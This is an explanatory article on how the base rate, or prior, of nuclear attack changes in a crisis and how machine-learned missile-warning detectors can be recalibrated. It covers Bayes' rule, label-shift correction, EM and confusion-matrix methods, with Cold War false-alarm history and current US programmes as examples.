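# Base-rate shifts in crises and the recalibration of nuclear attack probabilities

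## Why the reported probability of attack depends on the base rate

A nuclear early-warning system detects missiles flying towards a country and reports them to the people who would have to respond. The United States and the Soviet Union built such systems during the Cold War, and the United States is now rebuilding much of its own. At each alarm, the officers on duty have to judge how probable it is that an attack is really under way.

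The probability that an attack is under way depends on both what the sensors have recorded and how probable an attack was before they recorded it, which statisticians call the base rate or prior. In ordinary times the base rate of nuclear attack is very low. During a confrontation between nuclear powers it may rise by several orders of magnitude, and the same sensor reading should then indicate a higher probability of attack. A computer that displays a single figure, such as a 99 percent probability of attack, has already combined the evidence with a base rate that its designers fixed long before the crisis began.

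### The warning chain

Early warning of a missile attack starts with satellites, whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a burning missile engine seconds after launch. Computers turn the data into reports within minutes. According to *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987), an intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain can detect it within 15 minutes of launch. Missiles launched from submarines near the coast leave less time for every step.

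US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for US nuclear forces, issued an instruction on handling these data in 2011 and released a redacted copy in 2018. Hayes (2026) examines it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* and cautions that later rules may have replaced it. STRATCOM divides the task into three parts. Detection means distinguishing a missile launch or nuclear explosion from aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means using the launch's location and direction to determine whether it threatens US interests. Notification means sending the result to command centres. STRATCOM accepts that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Operators can adjust how often these reports occur, but a setting sensitive enough to detect more real launches also picks up more glare.

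Warning crews, the officers who assess sensor reports, pass their judgement up the chain of command. The commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian aerospace defence command, makes the formal assessment for North America. During the Cold War, the officers conferred at three levels. A Missile Display Conference was fairly routine. A Threat Assessment Conference was more serious and brought together the top duty officers at NORAD, the bomber and missile command in Nebraska, and the Pentagon. A Missile Attack Conference would have brought in all the senior leadership, including the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Borning writes that nobody had called one by 1987. The 2011 instruction instead uses the names National Event Conference and National Threat Conference.

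Most alarms went no further than the lowest levels. Hayes reproduces counts from a 1985 Naval Postgraduate School thesis. Routine display conferences more than doubled from the late 1970s to the early 1980s, and conferences to evaluate a possible threat rose fourfold, yet only six events led to a Threat Assessment Conference. Any estimate of a peacetime base rate has to start from records like these, which contain many alarms but no attacks.

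Tactical warning is a sensor indication that someone has launched an attack. Strategic warning comes earlier. STRATCOM defines it as notification that "enemy-initiated hostilities may be imminent", and expects it to come from intelligence, possibly days or longer before the first shot. Hayes notes that nuclear strategists normally have a longer horizon in mind, and one of his reviewers, Herb Lin, objected that "imminent" could cover both a sensor report minutes before an attack and a political judgement days before one. The two kinds of warning need to be kept separate in the calculation that follows, because strategic warning changes the base rate, while tactical warning is the evidence that an analyst then weighs against it.

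### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule determines how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* applies it to the US warning system and treats the probability of attack as a degree of belief, the only workable interpretation for an event with no track record from which to calculate a frequency. The sensors can miss a real signal or raise a false alert. There is little evidence for estimating the probability of either failure, so the resulting figures may be "fuzzy".

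The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 0.75 gives odds of 3 to 1, and a probability of one in a thousand gives odds of 1 to 999. Write A for an attack and E for the sensor evidence. The probability of an attack given the evidence is

P(A|E) = P(E|A) × P(A) / P(E)

The probability of no attack given the same evidence has the same form, with "not A" in place of A and the same P(E) underneath. Dividing the first by the second removes P(E), which is convenient, because nobody knows it:

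P(A|E) / P(not A|E) = [P(E|A) / P(E|not A)] × [P(A) / P(not A)]

The posterior odds of an attack equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The prior odds express the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if there is an attack than if there is none. The posterior is the probability of attack given the evidence.

Suppose engineers train a detector on a set of events, half of them attacks, and it learns the task well. It then outputs a 0.99 probability of attack, which is odds of 99 to 1. The odds in the training set were 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio of the evidence is 99. We can use that ratio to calculate the probability of attack under a different base rate.

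| Prior, per event | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (the training set) | 1 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| 1 in 20 | 1 to 19 | 5.2 to 1 | 84% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 to 999,999 | 1 to 10,101 | 0.01% |

The sensor readings are the same in every row. With these readings, a prior of one in a hundred gives an even chance of attack.

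The 9 percent figure tends to surprise people, but counting cases helps explain it. Suppose one event in a thousand is an attack, and evidence of this strength appears in 99 percent of attacks and 1 percent of other events, a ratio of 99. Among a thousand events, the one attack will almost certainly set off the alarm, and so will about ten of the 999 harmless events. About one in eleven alarms, or 9 percent, would therefore be a real attack. If one event in a million were an attack, there would be about ten thousand false alarms for each real one.

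An analyst also has to convert a prior per event before comparing it with a prior per year. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles as typical for an uneventful shift at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, where crews process the satellite data. If there are two shifts a day, that is about 4,400 to 14,600 launches a year. A prior of one in a million per launch is then equivalent to one attack every 70 to 230 years. During a regional war the belligerents may fire hundreds of missiles in a day, almost all of them conventional. The chance that any particular launch begins a nuclear attack can therefore fall while the chance of an attack that day rises. Confusing the two units can alone make an analyst's estimate wrong by a factor of ten or more.

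Under the principle of dual phenomenology, US practice requires two physically different types of sensor, usually infrared satellites and radar, to agree. If the radar evidence also has a likelihood ratio of 99 and the two sensors make their errors independently, the combined ratio is 99 × 99, or 9,801. With a prior of one in a thousand, adding the radar evidence raises the posterior from 9 percent to 91 percent. With a prior of one in twenty, the posterior reaches 99.8 percent, but with one in a million it is still only about 1 percent.

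This calculation depends heavily on the two systems' errors being independent. Borning considered simultaneous false alerts from both systems very unlikely in normal circumstances, which seems right when the cause is solar glare or a faulty component inside one sensor. But if the object is a real rocket on a harmless mission, the satellite and the radar will both correctly detect it, and their agreement will raise the odds of an attack by much less than a factor of 99. The crew also has only the satellite evidence until an incoming missile reaches radar coverage.

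### Why a well-tested detector can be badly wrong in use

No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so there are no recordings of one. A training set made only from real launches would contain thousands of harmless launches and no attacks, and a program that always answered "no attack" would get a perfect score on it. Developers therefore have to simulate attacks and decide how many to include. Half is a natural choice because it gives the program plenty of examples of both classes, but a tenth or a hundredth would also be defensible. Developers choose the share of attacks in the set (the training prior) to help the program learn, and they don't base it on any facts about international politics.

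There is no public record of how developers of missile-warning software make this choice. The nearest published evidence concerns a Space Force laboratory that adapts commercial AI for decision support in battle management. The laboratory starts by training systems on synthetic data, according to Autonomy Global's *Humans and Machines, A Match Made In and For the Heavens*.

Testing will not normally expose the problem. A detector is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, which testers check by collecting the cases that scored 0.99 and counting the attacks among them. If they draw their test cases from the same half-and-half mixture, they will find 99 attacks in every hundred and rightly certify the detector as well calibrated. In operational use, where perhaps one event in a million is an attack, only about one in ten thousand of its 0.99 alarms will be real.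 The software is the same, but calibration depends on the population of cases as well as the detector.

In peacetime, the crew would notice the discrepancy fairly soon. At the Buckley volumes, a detector that gave such a score to 1 percent of harmless launches would raise a false alarm every three to eight days. The crew would learn to discount the alarms, or the engineers would make the detector less sensitive. Either change would build in the peacetime base rate, making the estimated probability of attack more accurate in peacetime but too low once a crisis began.

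Correcting the base rate does not fix bad evidence. Borning recounts that on 5 October 1960 the NORAD system indicated a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty. The radar at Thule in Greenland had detected the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying the system. Suppose the figure had come from a detector that assumed even odds of attack, which implies a likelihood ratio of 999. A prior of one in a million would have reduced the probability of attack to 0.1 percent, but a prior of one in twenty would have reduced it only to 98 percent. Because the moon rises whether or not there is an attack, the true likelihood ratio was about 1, and the reading should not have changed either prior. A very low base rate therefore protects a warning system from its own design errors, but a crisis raises the base rate and removes much of that protection. Similarly, if a detector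 has learned from simulated attacks, its likelihood ratio is only as good as the simulation.

### Machine learning in missile warning in 2025 and 2026

As far as is publicly known, the United States has not fielded a system that gives commanders a machine-learned probability of nuclear attack. The 0.99 detector is a model for reasoning about such a system. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green describe decades of reliance on automated systems with hand-written rules, and they judged machine learning too immature at the time to run nuclear operations independently of human control. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (November 2026), Agahi still describes the existing early-warning systems as semi-automated and says AI could improve how they process, verify and present information.

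The sensors used for missile warning are changing quickly. In AFA's *Missile Warning and Tracking for Next-Gen Threats* (2025), Colonel Ernest Schmitt, then commander of the Space Force unit that provides missile warning, describes working with three constellations of infrared satellites and two types of ground radar. The Space Force has since retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, which had watched for launches since 1970 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). Older descriptions of the US system that give those satellites a central place are therefore out of date. Some of the replacements exist only as designs, including a second batch of medium-orbit satellites that has passed a design review, according to Space Systems Command's *USSF’s Resilient Missile Warning Program Achieves Critical Design Milestone*.

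The clearest case of machine learning in service is FORGE, a ground system that processes data from the warning satellites. Oxford (2025), in *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system*, reports that the Space Force accepted the system's second operational delivery on 23 September 2025, for a squadron at Buckley. Matt McHugh of SciTec, the contractor, says that the software has "AI/ML throughout the stack" and that this lets crews detect stealthier threats sooner and track them for longer. This is a supplier's description of its own product, and it covers finding and tracking missiles but not judging whether they amount to a nuclear attack. Schmitt, speaking six months earlier, expected FORGE to show all the fused data to an operator, who would make the decision.

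Other uses are still plans or suggestions. Space Systems Command's *The Guardian's Edge* mentions an application that helps a warning unit instantly identify the type of missile it is tracking, but only as an example of what specialised AI "could include". Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in command and control for Golden Dome, the planned US missile-defence system. That system was still taking form in September 2026.

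Richard Correll, the commander of STRATCOM, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that his command's duties include missile threat assessment and nuclear command and control. In GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he says that AI will not replace humans for key decisions, though it can flag signs of change long before an analyst would spot them. He also says the country is "not where we need to be yet" on integrating new technology generally.

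A person with authority over the decision may still trust the number on a screen too much. Horowitz and colleagues discuss automation bias, the tendency to surrender judgement to a machine that is usually right. In 2003 US Patriot crews in Iraq had the final say over firing and still shot down two friendly aircraft, acting on incorrect automated signals. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported a false alarm with its "highest" confidence. STRATCOM's instruction requires "unambiguous" warning, a standard that Hayes thinks is misleading, if not delusional, because real information is usually so degraded. An officer taught to expect unambiguous warning may well treat a reported 0.99 as unambiguous.

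The Pentagon has asked industry for something close to the detector in the example. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes a solicitation from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, with bids due on 24 September 2026. The software should issue "confidence-scored alerts" on space and missile threats, preferably within two seconds of receiving the data, and send them to human analysts or fully automated workflows. So far this is only a request for tools, and nuclear attack assessment is not its stated purpose.

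The requested software is to draw on classified intelligence reports as well as radar and satellite data, so its score would combine strategic and tactical warning. An officer who then raised the score because relations with the adversary had worsened might be counting the same intelligence twice. To avoid that, the officer would need to know which base rate the score already includes, and Military Times mentions no requirement for bidders to disclose it.

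## Replacing the training base rate with a new one

Anyone who knows the base rate in a detector's training data, and has a better one, can correct the detector's output with a short calculation, without access to the sensor data or any change to the software. Other fields use the same calculation because their training data often misstate how common something is. For example, medical researchers often recruit equal numbers of patients and healthy people, so a program trained on their data calculates probabilities as if half the population were ill. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) introduce the correction with this example in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* and call the formula "well-known".

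### Deriving the correction

For each class of event (here, attack and no attack), let s be the detector's output, q the training prior and r the new prior. Bayes' rule makes s proportional to q multiplied by the probability of the evidence given that class. Dividing s by q therefore removes the training prior, and multiplying the result by r puts the new prior in its place. The results no longer add up to one, so the last step divides each of them by their total:

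corrected output for class i = [s(i) × r(i)/q(i)] / [sum over all classes j of s(j) × r(j)/q(j)]

The detector trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events reports a 0.99 probability of attack. If the new prior is one in a thousand, the weight for an attack is 0.99 × 0.001/0.5, or 0.00198, and the weight for a harmless event is 0.01 × 0.999/0.5, or 0.01998. Dividing the attack weight by the sum of the two gives 9 percent, the same answer as multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio.

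With two classes, the correction is simpler still in logarithms:

log(new odds) = log(odds reported by the detector) + log(new prior odds) − log(training prior odds)

The last two terms don't depend on what the sensors recorded, so the correction adds the same constant to the log-odds of every reading. Replacing a training prior of one half with one in a million subtracts 6 from the base-ten logarithm of the odds. If a crisis then raises the prior to one in a thousand, the correction adds 3 back. Neither change affects which of two readings looks more like an attack.

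The change in the probability itself varies with the original output. With a new prior of one in twenty, an output of 0.5 falls by 45 percentage points, to 5 percent. An output of 0.99 falls by 15 points, and one of 0.9999 falls by 0.2 points. An officer who allowed for a crisis by adding a fixed number of percentage points to every reading would be wrong over most of the scale.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves the two-class formula as a theorem about true probabilities, which holds however the detector arrives at its estimates. He also thinks a developer who doesn't know the base rate when training begins can reasonably train on equal numbers of both classes and correct the output once a base rate is available. By this argument, developers can train a missile detector on data that is half attacks, provided they correct its output before showing it to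 a crew.

The correction requires a record of the training prior, because the detector's output alone does not reveal it. If developers had used one attack in ten examples instead of one in two, an output of 0.99 would imply a likelihood ratio of 891 instead of 99. With a new prior of one in a thousand, the corrected probability would be 47 percent instead of 9 percent.

The derivation also assumes label shift, meaning that how common each class is changes, but the signals it produces stay the same. Saerens and colleagues point out that this holds if developers chose their training examples by class alone, regardless of the measurements. A crisis can break the assumption by changing the signals that a class produces.

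### When an alarm has several possible explanations

"No attack" covers very different events. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers* lists a training exercise, a weather phenomenon and a malfunction as events that one country could mistake for another's attack. Real launches can also cause alarm. Odom's memorandum of 15 March 1980 to the US national security adviser, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported launches from a site in the Kurile Islands. The launches were "not unusual", but the area one missile might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, and officers convened a Threat Assessment Conference.

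The formula works for any number of classes. Suppose engineers train a detector on equal numbers of massive attacks, single hostile launches, space launches, missile tests and natural phenomena such as glare. The table shows the same reading in three situations. The rates are invented and give the expected number of events per year. They don't need to add up to one to serve as priors, because the formula divides by the total at the end.

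| Class | Detector output | Events a year, peacetime | Corrected, peacetime | Events a year, crisis | Corrected, crisis | Corrected, crisis with tests suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massive attack | 0.990 | 0.001 | 0.04% | 0.52 | 17% | 42% |
| Single hostile launch | 0.002 | 0.001 | below 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Space launch | 0.001 | 200 | 8% | 200 | 7% | 16% |
| Missile test | 0.006 | 300 | 72% | 300 | 60% | 1% |
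| Natural phenomenon | 0.001 | 500 | 20% | 500 | 17% | 41% |

In peacetime the reading is most probably a test. The crisis changes only the rates of the two hostile classes, and the probability of a massive attack rises from 0.04 percent to 17 percent. In the last column the adversary has also cut its tests from 300 a year to three. The expected rate of attack is unchanged from the previous column, but the probability of attack more than doubles because tests, the most likely harmless explanation, have become rare. Strategic warning can therefore matter even when it does not directly concern the adversary's intentions. An analyst who learns that a test range has closed, or that a space launch is due that morning, has a reason to change the corrected probability.

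This example also shows why the software needs to keep all five outputs. If it displayed only "massive attack, 0.99" and a crew corrected that figure by treating the other four classes as one, they would get about 23 percent with tests suspended, instead of 42 percent. They could not know that most of the remaining 0.01 had belonged to tests.

Reweighting cannot help with a class that the developers left out. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon registered a space object as a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* describes the object as an orbiting rocket. None of the five classes in the table fits an old rocket in orbit or a failed computer component. Whatever priors were chosen, the detector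 would have to divide its output among those five classes.

### Calibrating the output first

The correction assumes that the detector's output is a calibrated probability under the training prior. If the detector outputs 0.99 when the observed frequency is 0.95, the corrected probability will also be wrong. Developers therefore need to calibrate the detector under its training prior before anyone replaces that prior.

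Errors matter most near 0 and 1. With a half-and-half training set the likelihood ratio is s/(1 − s), where s is the output for attack. Changing s from 0.500 to 0.501 changes the ratio by 0.4 percent. The same change of 0.001 from 0.990 to 0.991 raises the ratio by 11 percent, and going from 0.999 to 0.998 cuts it in half. The outputs that cause alarm all lie at this end of the scale:

| Output under a training prior of one half | Likelihood ratio | Probability of attack with a prior of 1 in 1,000 |
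|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 91% |

The first and last outputs differ by less than one percentage point, so even rounding on a display matters. A screen showing 99 percent could mean anything from 98.5 to 99.5 percent, which with this prior corresponds to an attack probability between 6 and 17 percent. A warning system should therefore report the likelihood ratio or its logarithm, and the rounded percentage only as an extra, if at all.

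Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, combine calibration and correction. They set aside labelled cases not used to train the detector, group them by output, and replace each output with the frequency observed in its group. They then apply the formula to those frequencies. In a simulation, they trained a simple classifier on equally common classes and tested it on data in which one class made up 80 percent of cases. The uncorrected probabilities no longer matched the observed frequencies, while the corrected ones matched almost perfectly.

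They also prove a limit on how much calibration error can grow. If the new priors are exactly right, the error after correction is at most 2r times the error before it, where r is the largest ratio of new to training prior among the classes divided by the smallest. Going from a training prior of one half to one in twenty gives an r of 19, so the error could grow up to 38 times. Going to one in a million gives an r of about a million, which makes the guarantee worthless, since a probability can't be wrong by more than one. The limit is a worst case, and when the prior falls, outputs near 0 become more accurate while those near 1 become less accurate. If developers had trained the detector on very few attacks and a crisis raised the prior, errors near 0 would grow.

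Testing can't easily remove these errors. Among 1,000 cases that score 0.999, testers should expect to find one harmless event. If they found two, the true likelihood ratio might be half what the detector implies, or they might have been unlucky. It would take tens of thousands of such cases to tell which, and every attack among them would be simulated.

Some common methods give outputs that are too extreme. Elkan discusses naive Bayesian classifiers, which treat every measurement as independent evidence. They tend to rank cases correctly, but most of their outputs are too close to 0 or 1. A missile detector would make this error if it counted several measurements of the same flame as separate pieces of evidence. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, attribute overconfidence in neural networks to fitting the training data too closely. The method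 they tested for reducing overconfidence helped when the training classes were equal in size, but often lowered accuracy when some classes had few examples. Calibration is also estimated from data, so it can go wrong for the same reason as the detector.

### Reweighting or retraining

Developers could instead retrain the detector on a mixture that matches the new base rate. Sipka and colleagues compared the two approaches on standard collections of labelled photographs. In the "skewed" sets, a few classes had most of the photographs, and in the "even" sets, every class had the same number. The researchers knew the new priors exactly. The figures are percentages of photographs classified correctly.

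| Collection, with training set and test set | Uncorrected | Reweighted | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, skewed to even | 31.7 | 34.1 | 22.4 |
| CIFAR100, even to skewed | 63.8 | 69.1 | 67.3 |
| Places365, skewed to even | 25.1 | 33.0 | 25.0 |
| ImageNet, skewed to even | 34.3 | 37.3 | 30.0 |

Reweighting did better than retraining in all four cases, and in three of them retraining did slightly or much worse than doing nothing. This is probably because the retrained network saw the few examples of a rare class over and over. The researchers ran each retraining only once but the other methods five or ten times, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Elkan reached a similar conclusion, arguing that changing the mix of training examples has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods. He recommends training on the data as given and then calculating with the resulting probabilities.

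For missile warning, practical considerations favor reweighting over retraining more strongly than the difference in accuracy does. A crisis may change the base rate several times in a day. Reweighting takes a fraction of a second and doesn't change the tested software, while each retraining produces a new detector that someone would have to test. A training set with one attack per million events would also need a hundred million events to include a hundred attacks.

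Sipka and colleagues found that in most cases reweighting worked best when they estimated the training prior by averaging the detector's own outputs on its training set, rather than by using the share of each class in that set. On Places365 the choice made a difference of five percentage points. The base rate a network learns can evidently differ from the one in its training data, so developers should measure the learned rate.

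Earlier experiments by Saerens and colleagues show that the benefit of the correction depends on the size of the shift. They trained a neural network on artificial data with two equal classes and varied the mixture in the test set. When one class made up 10 percent of the test set, correcting with the true priors raised accuracy from 90.1 to 94.0 percent. When the classes were equal, as in training, the correction made no difference. They also tried three sets of medical records in which the smaller class made up 20 percent. Accuracy rose from 67.4 to 78.3 percent for diabetes and from 68.0 to 79.1 percent for liver disorders, but only from 91.3 to 92.6 percent for breast cancer, where the network already made few errors.

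Correcting for a new base rate can also make probabilities less accurate. In *Shift Happens*, Heiser, Allikivi and Kull (2021) ran 17,527 tests with four kinds of artificial change to the data, only one of which was a pure change in the priors. They scored the probabilities as well as the final classification, and supplied either the exact class shares or shares that were wrong by one to eight percentage points. Even with the exact shares, the standard formula sometimes made the score worse. Their own method usually did better on average, but it adjusts a batch of predictions together until their average matches the known class shares, and a warning crew has only one alarm to judge.

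None of these studies tests conditions close to those of nuclear warning. Going from equal classes to a 10 percent share changes the prior odds by a factor of nine, whereas the missile detector may need a factor of a million. Classification accuracy is also nearly useless as a measure when attacks are that rare. The algebra holds for shifts of any size, but the experiments support it only for modest ones, and they suggest that errors in the inputs will cause more trouble than the formula.

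### Stating the prior as a rate

A prior stated per event changes with the number of harmless launches and requires someone to decide what counts as an event. Stating the prior per unit of time avoids both problems.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, use Poisson processes to model false alarms, which treat them as arriving at random at some average rate. The same idea gives a simple form of Bayes' rule. In a short interval, the probability that an attack begins and triggers the alarm is the attack rate, multiplied by the length of the interval and by the probability that the system detects an attack. The probability of a false alarm that looks the same is the rate of such false alarms multiplied by the same length of time. Dividing the first by the second removes the interval:

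posterior odds = (attack rate × detection probability) / rate of false alarms that look the same

The rates can be per year, week or hour, as long as both use the same unit. The result also doesn't depend on the number of harmless launches, so it stays the same if a regional war adds thousands of launches that never look like a nuclear attack.

The *Appendix and Supplement* to that article, by Barrett and colleagues, reports that the United States held either zero or two Threat Assessment Conferences in each year from 1977 to 1983, which gives a starting point for the false-alarm rate. If there are two serious false alarms a year and the system is almost certain to detect an attack, an attack rate of one in a thousand a year gives posterior odds of 0.001/2, or 0.0005, a probability of 0.05 percent. If a crisis raises the risk of attack to 1 percent a week, or 0.52 a year, the odds become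 0.52/2, or 0.26, and the probability is about 21 percent.

The detection probability has little influence here. If the system detected only half of all attacks, the crisis figure would fall to 12 percent. The false-alarm rate matters more, and historical records give different values for it. The Harvard Crimson reports five Threat Assessment Conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, which is inconsistent with a maximum of two a year. Five in 18 months is 3.3 a year, which would make the crisis probability 14 percent. If Hayes's six conferences were the only ones in the seven years to 1983, the rate would be 0.86 a year and the probability would be 38 percent.

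"Looks the same" is also a demanding condition. The system generates many more minor alarms than serious ones, so the same attack rate leads to very different conclusions depending on how far an alarm has gone:

| Kind of alarm | False alarms a year | Probability of attack at 1 in 1,000 a year | Probability of attack at 1% a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine display conference | 2,470 | 0.00004% | 0.02% |
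| Conference on a possible attack | 99 | 0.001% | 0.5% |
| Threat Assessment Conference | 2 | 0.05% | 21% |
| A pattern seen falsely once in ten years | 0.1 | 1% | 84% |

The first two rates come from the Harvard Crimson, which counted 3,703 routine conferences and 148 about a possible attack in the same 18 months. Barrett and colleagues give 43 to 255 missile display conferences a year. That range fits the Crimson's smaller count and is far below its larger one, so the two sources probably use "missile display conference" for different things. Anyone who takes a false-alarm rate from these records has to check which conferences it covers. The last row is hypothetical and represents a reading that is much harder to produce by accident, such as hundreds of missiles on tracks that two kinds of sensor confirm.

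The probabilities in the last column, for a risk of 1 percent a week, would fall if false alarms became more frequent during a confrontation. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD data to estimate about a 50 percent chance that a lengthy crisis would include a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack under a launch-on-warning policy. If "lengthy" means 30 days, that is a rate of about eight severe false alarms a year, and the 21 percent in the example would fall to 6 percent. Officers can check a false-alarm rate against their own logs, but they have no such record for checking the assumed risk of 1 percent a week.

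## Estimating the new base rate from the detector's own data

Statisticians have developed several methods for estimating a new base rate from a detector's own recent readings, without establishing what each new event really was. These methods work well in image recognition and suit medical diagnosis. They cannot supply a crisis prior for nuclear attack, but they can still help with the harmless events.

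*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) explains the idea with a medical example. A hospital trains a program on chest X-rays from a period when 0.1 percent of patients had pneumonia. The following January, the program classifies 5 percent of patients as having pneumonia. If the disease looks the same on an X-ray as before, it must have become more common. The true share is probably above 5 percent, because a program trained when pneumonia was rare will classify too many doubtful cases as healthy. The methods below estimate the true share, and all assume label shift.

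### Expectation maximisation

Saerens and colleagues proposed the best-known method along with their correction formula. The formula needs a prior, and the average of a batch of corrected outputs is itself an estimate of the prior. Their procedure, called expectation maximisation or EM, goes back and forth between the two until they agree. It needs the detector's training prior and its calibrated outputs for a batch of new events:

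1. Take the training prior as the first guess at the new prior.
2. Correct every output in the batch, using the current guess.
3. Average the corrected outputs for each class, and take the averages as the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events gives only two outputs, 0.9 and 0.1. In a batch of 100 events, 20 score 0.9 and 80 score 0.1. The average output is 26 percent, which becomes the second guess at the share of attacks. Correcting the original outputs with a prior of 26 percent gives an average of 18 percent, and the following rounds give 15 and 14 percent. The guesses settle at 12.5 percent, the share that makes this batch of readings most probable.

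*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) proves that the likelihood has no local peaks below its maximum, so the procedure can't get stuck at one.

The gains can be large. Sipka and colleagues trained a network on equal numbers of photographs of 365 kinds of place, then tested it on a set in which a few kinds were much more common than the rest. EM raised accuracy from 58.2 to 82.6 percent, while supplying the true priors raised it to 88.1 percent. EM also improved a program that identifies 10,000 plant species, raising its accuracy from 38.0 to 41.4 percent with only 2,072 test photographs.

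### Inverting the confusion matrix

An older approach uses the detector's known error rates. A confusion matrix records how often a detector assigns events of each true class to each possible class. If the detector in the example flags 90 percent of attacks and 10 percent of harmless events, and it flags 20 percent of a new batch, then

share of attacks = (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 12.5%

This agrees with EM. With more classes, the same step becomes a set of linear equations, solved by inverting the matrix. Black-box shift estimation, the version developed by Lipton and his co-authors, solves for the ratio of new to training prior in each class. It needs labelled examples to measure the matrix and an unlabelled batch to measure how often the detector now chooses each class. The detector's outputs don't have to be calibrated, or even accurate, as long as they distinguish the classes to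 some extent. Every class in the new data must also appear in the training data.

Lipton and colleagues proved that the squared error of the estimated ratios shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of labelled examples and the number of new events. The error grows with the size of the shift and with the detector's tendency to confuse classes. For missile warning, developers can simulate as many labelled examples as they like, but they cannot control the number of new events.

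In small batches, the equations can give impossible answers. Sipka and colleagues give the example of a detector that is right 80 percent of the time for each of two classes and assigns every event in a batch to the first class. Solving the equations then gives a share of 133 percent for the first class and minus 33 percent for the second. Lipton and colleagues set negative ratios to zero. Sipka and colleagues consider only shares between 0 and 100 percent and choose those that best fit the detector's decisions. On ImageNet, with a skewed training set and an even test set, simple inversion cut accuracy from 34.3 to 19.0 percent, while the constrained search, using the detector's probabilities to build the matrix, raised it from 34.3 to 35.9 percent.

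Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, deal with small batches by regularisation, which means penalising large estimated shifts. They then multiply the estimated shift by a number λ between 0 and 1:

ratio used for each class = 1 + λ × (estimated ratio − 1)

λ is 1 for a large batch, so the estimate applies in full, and 0 for a very small one, so the detector keeps its training prior. In tests on small batches of digits and photographs, a partial correction gave accuracy at least 10 percent higher than either a full correction or none.

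For attack warning, this default is dangerous. The training prior in the example is one half, so a cautious estimator would default to treating half of all events as attacks. Even with λ at 0.99 and an estimated attack share of zero, the formula gives a ratio of 0.01 and so a prior of one in two hundred, which would come entirely from the developers' choice of training data.

### Calibration, and methods that update event by event

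EM averages probabilities, so it gives wrong answers if those probabilities are systematically too high for one class. Alexandari and colleagues found that such a bias often remains after temperature scaling, a popular calibration method that divides all of a neural network's raw scores by the same number. They added a separate constant for each class, fitted the divisor and the constants on held-out labelled data, and then ran EM on the calibrated outputs. In their experiments on digits, photographs and eye scans, this did better than black-box shift estimation and its regularised form.

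They also take the training prior from the detector's average output, as Sipka and colleagues later did. If EM started from the share of labels instead, and that share differed from the average output, EM would report a shift even when nothing had changed. But Zhang, Batista and Kanhere got better results with the share of labels in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), so it isn't settled which method is better. The added constants don't always help. When Sipka and colleagues used them on the skewed ImageNet set, accuracy after EM fell from 34.6 to 27.3 percent.

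Zhang and his co-authors propose a method that starts with the events the detector classifies most confidently and counts their classes to get a first estimate of the prior. It then takes the remaining events in order of confidence, corrects each one with the current estimate, and adds its most probable class to the count. Finally, it corrects the whole batch with the final count. The table shows the mean squared errors in the estimated ratios, in thousandths, so lower is better. These results are for ten kinds of photograph, with severe shifts and 2,500 labelled examples for calibration.

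| Method | No calibration | Temperature scaling with class constants | Separate scaling for each class, with constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the detector's choices | 50.1 | – | – |
| Regularised inversion | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| EM | 14.1 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Incremental update | 12.6 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

Regularised inversion is best without calibration, and the incremental method is best with it. But even the smallest error in the table, 0.8 thousandths, means that the estimated share of a typical class is off by about 0.3 percentage points, with test batches of thousands of photographs. An error of that size is harmless for photographs, but it is nearly 3,000 times a prior of one in a million.

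Zhang and colleagues also report that correcting for a severe shift raised overall accuracy slightly but made the network miss many more examples of the rare classes, and in missile warning the rare class is an attack.

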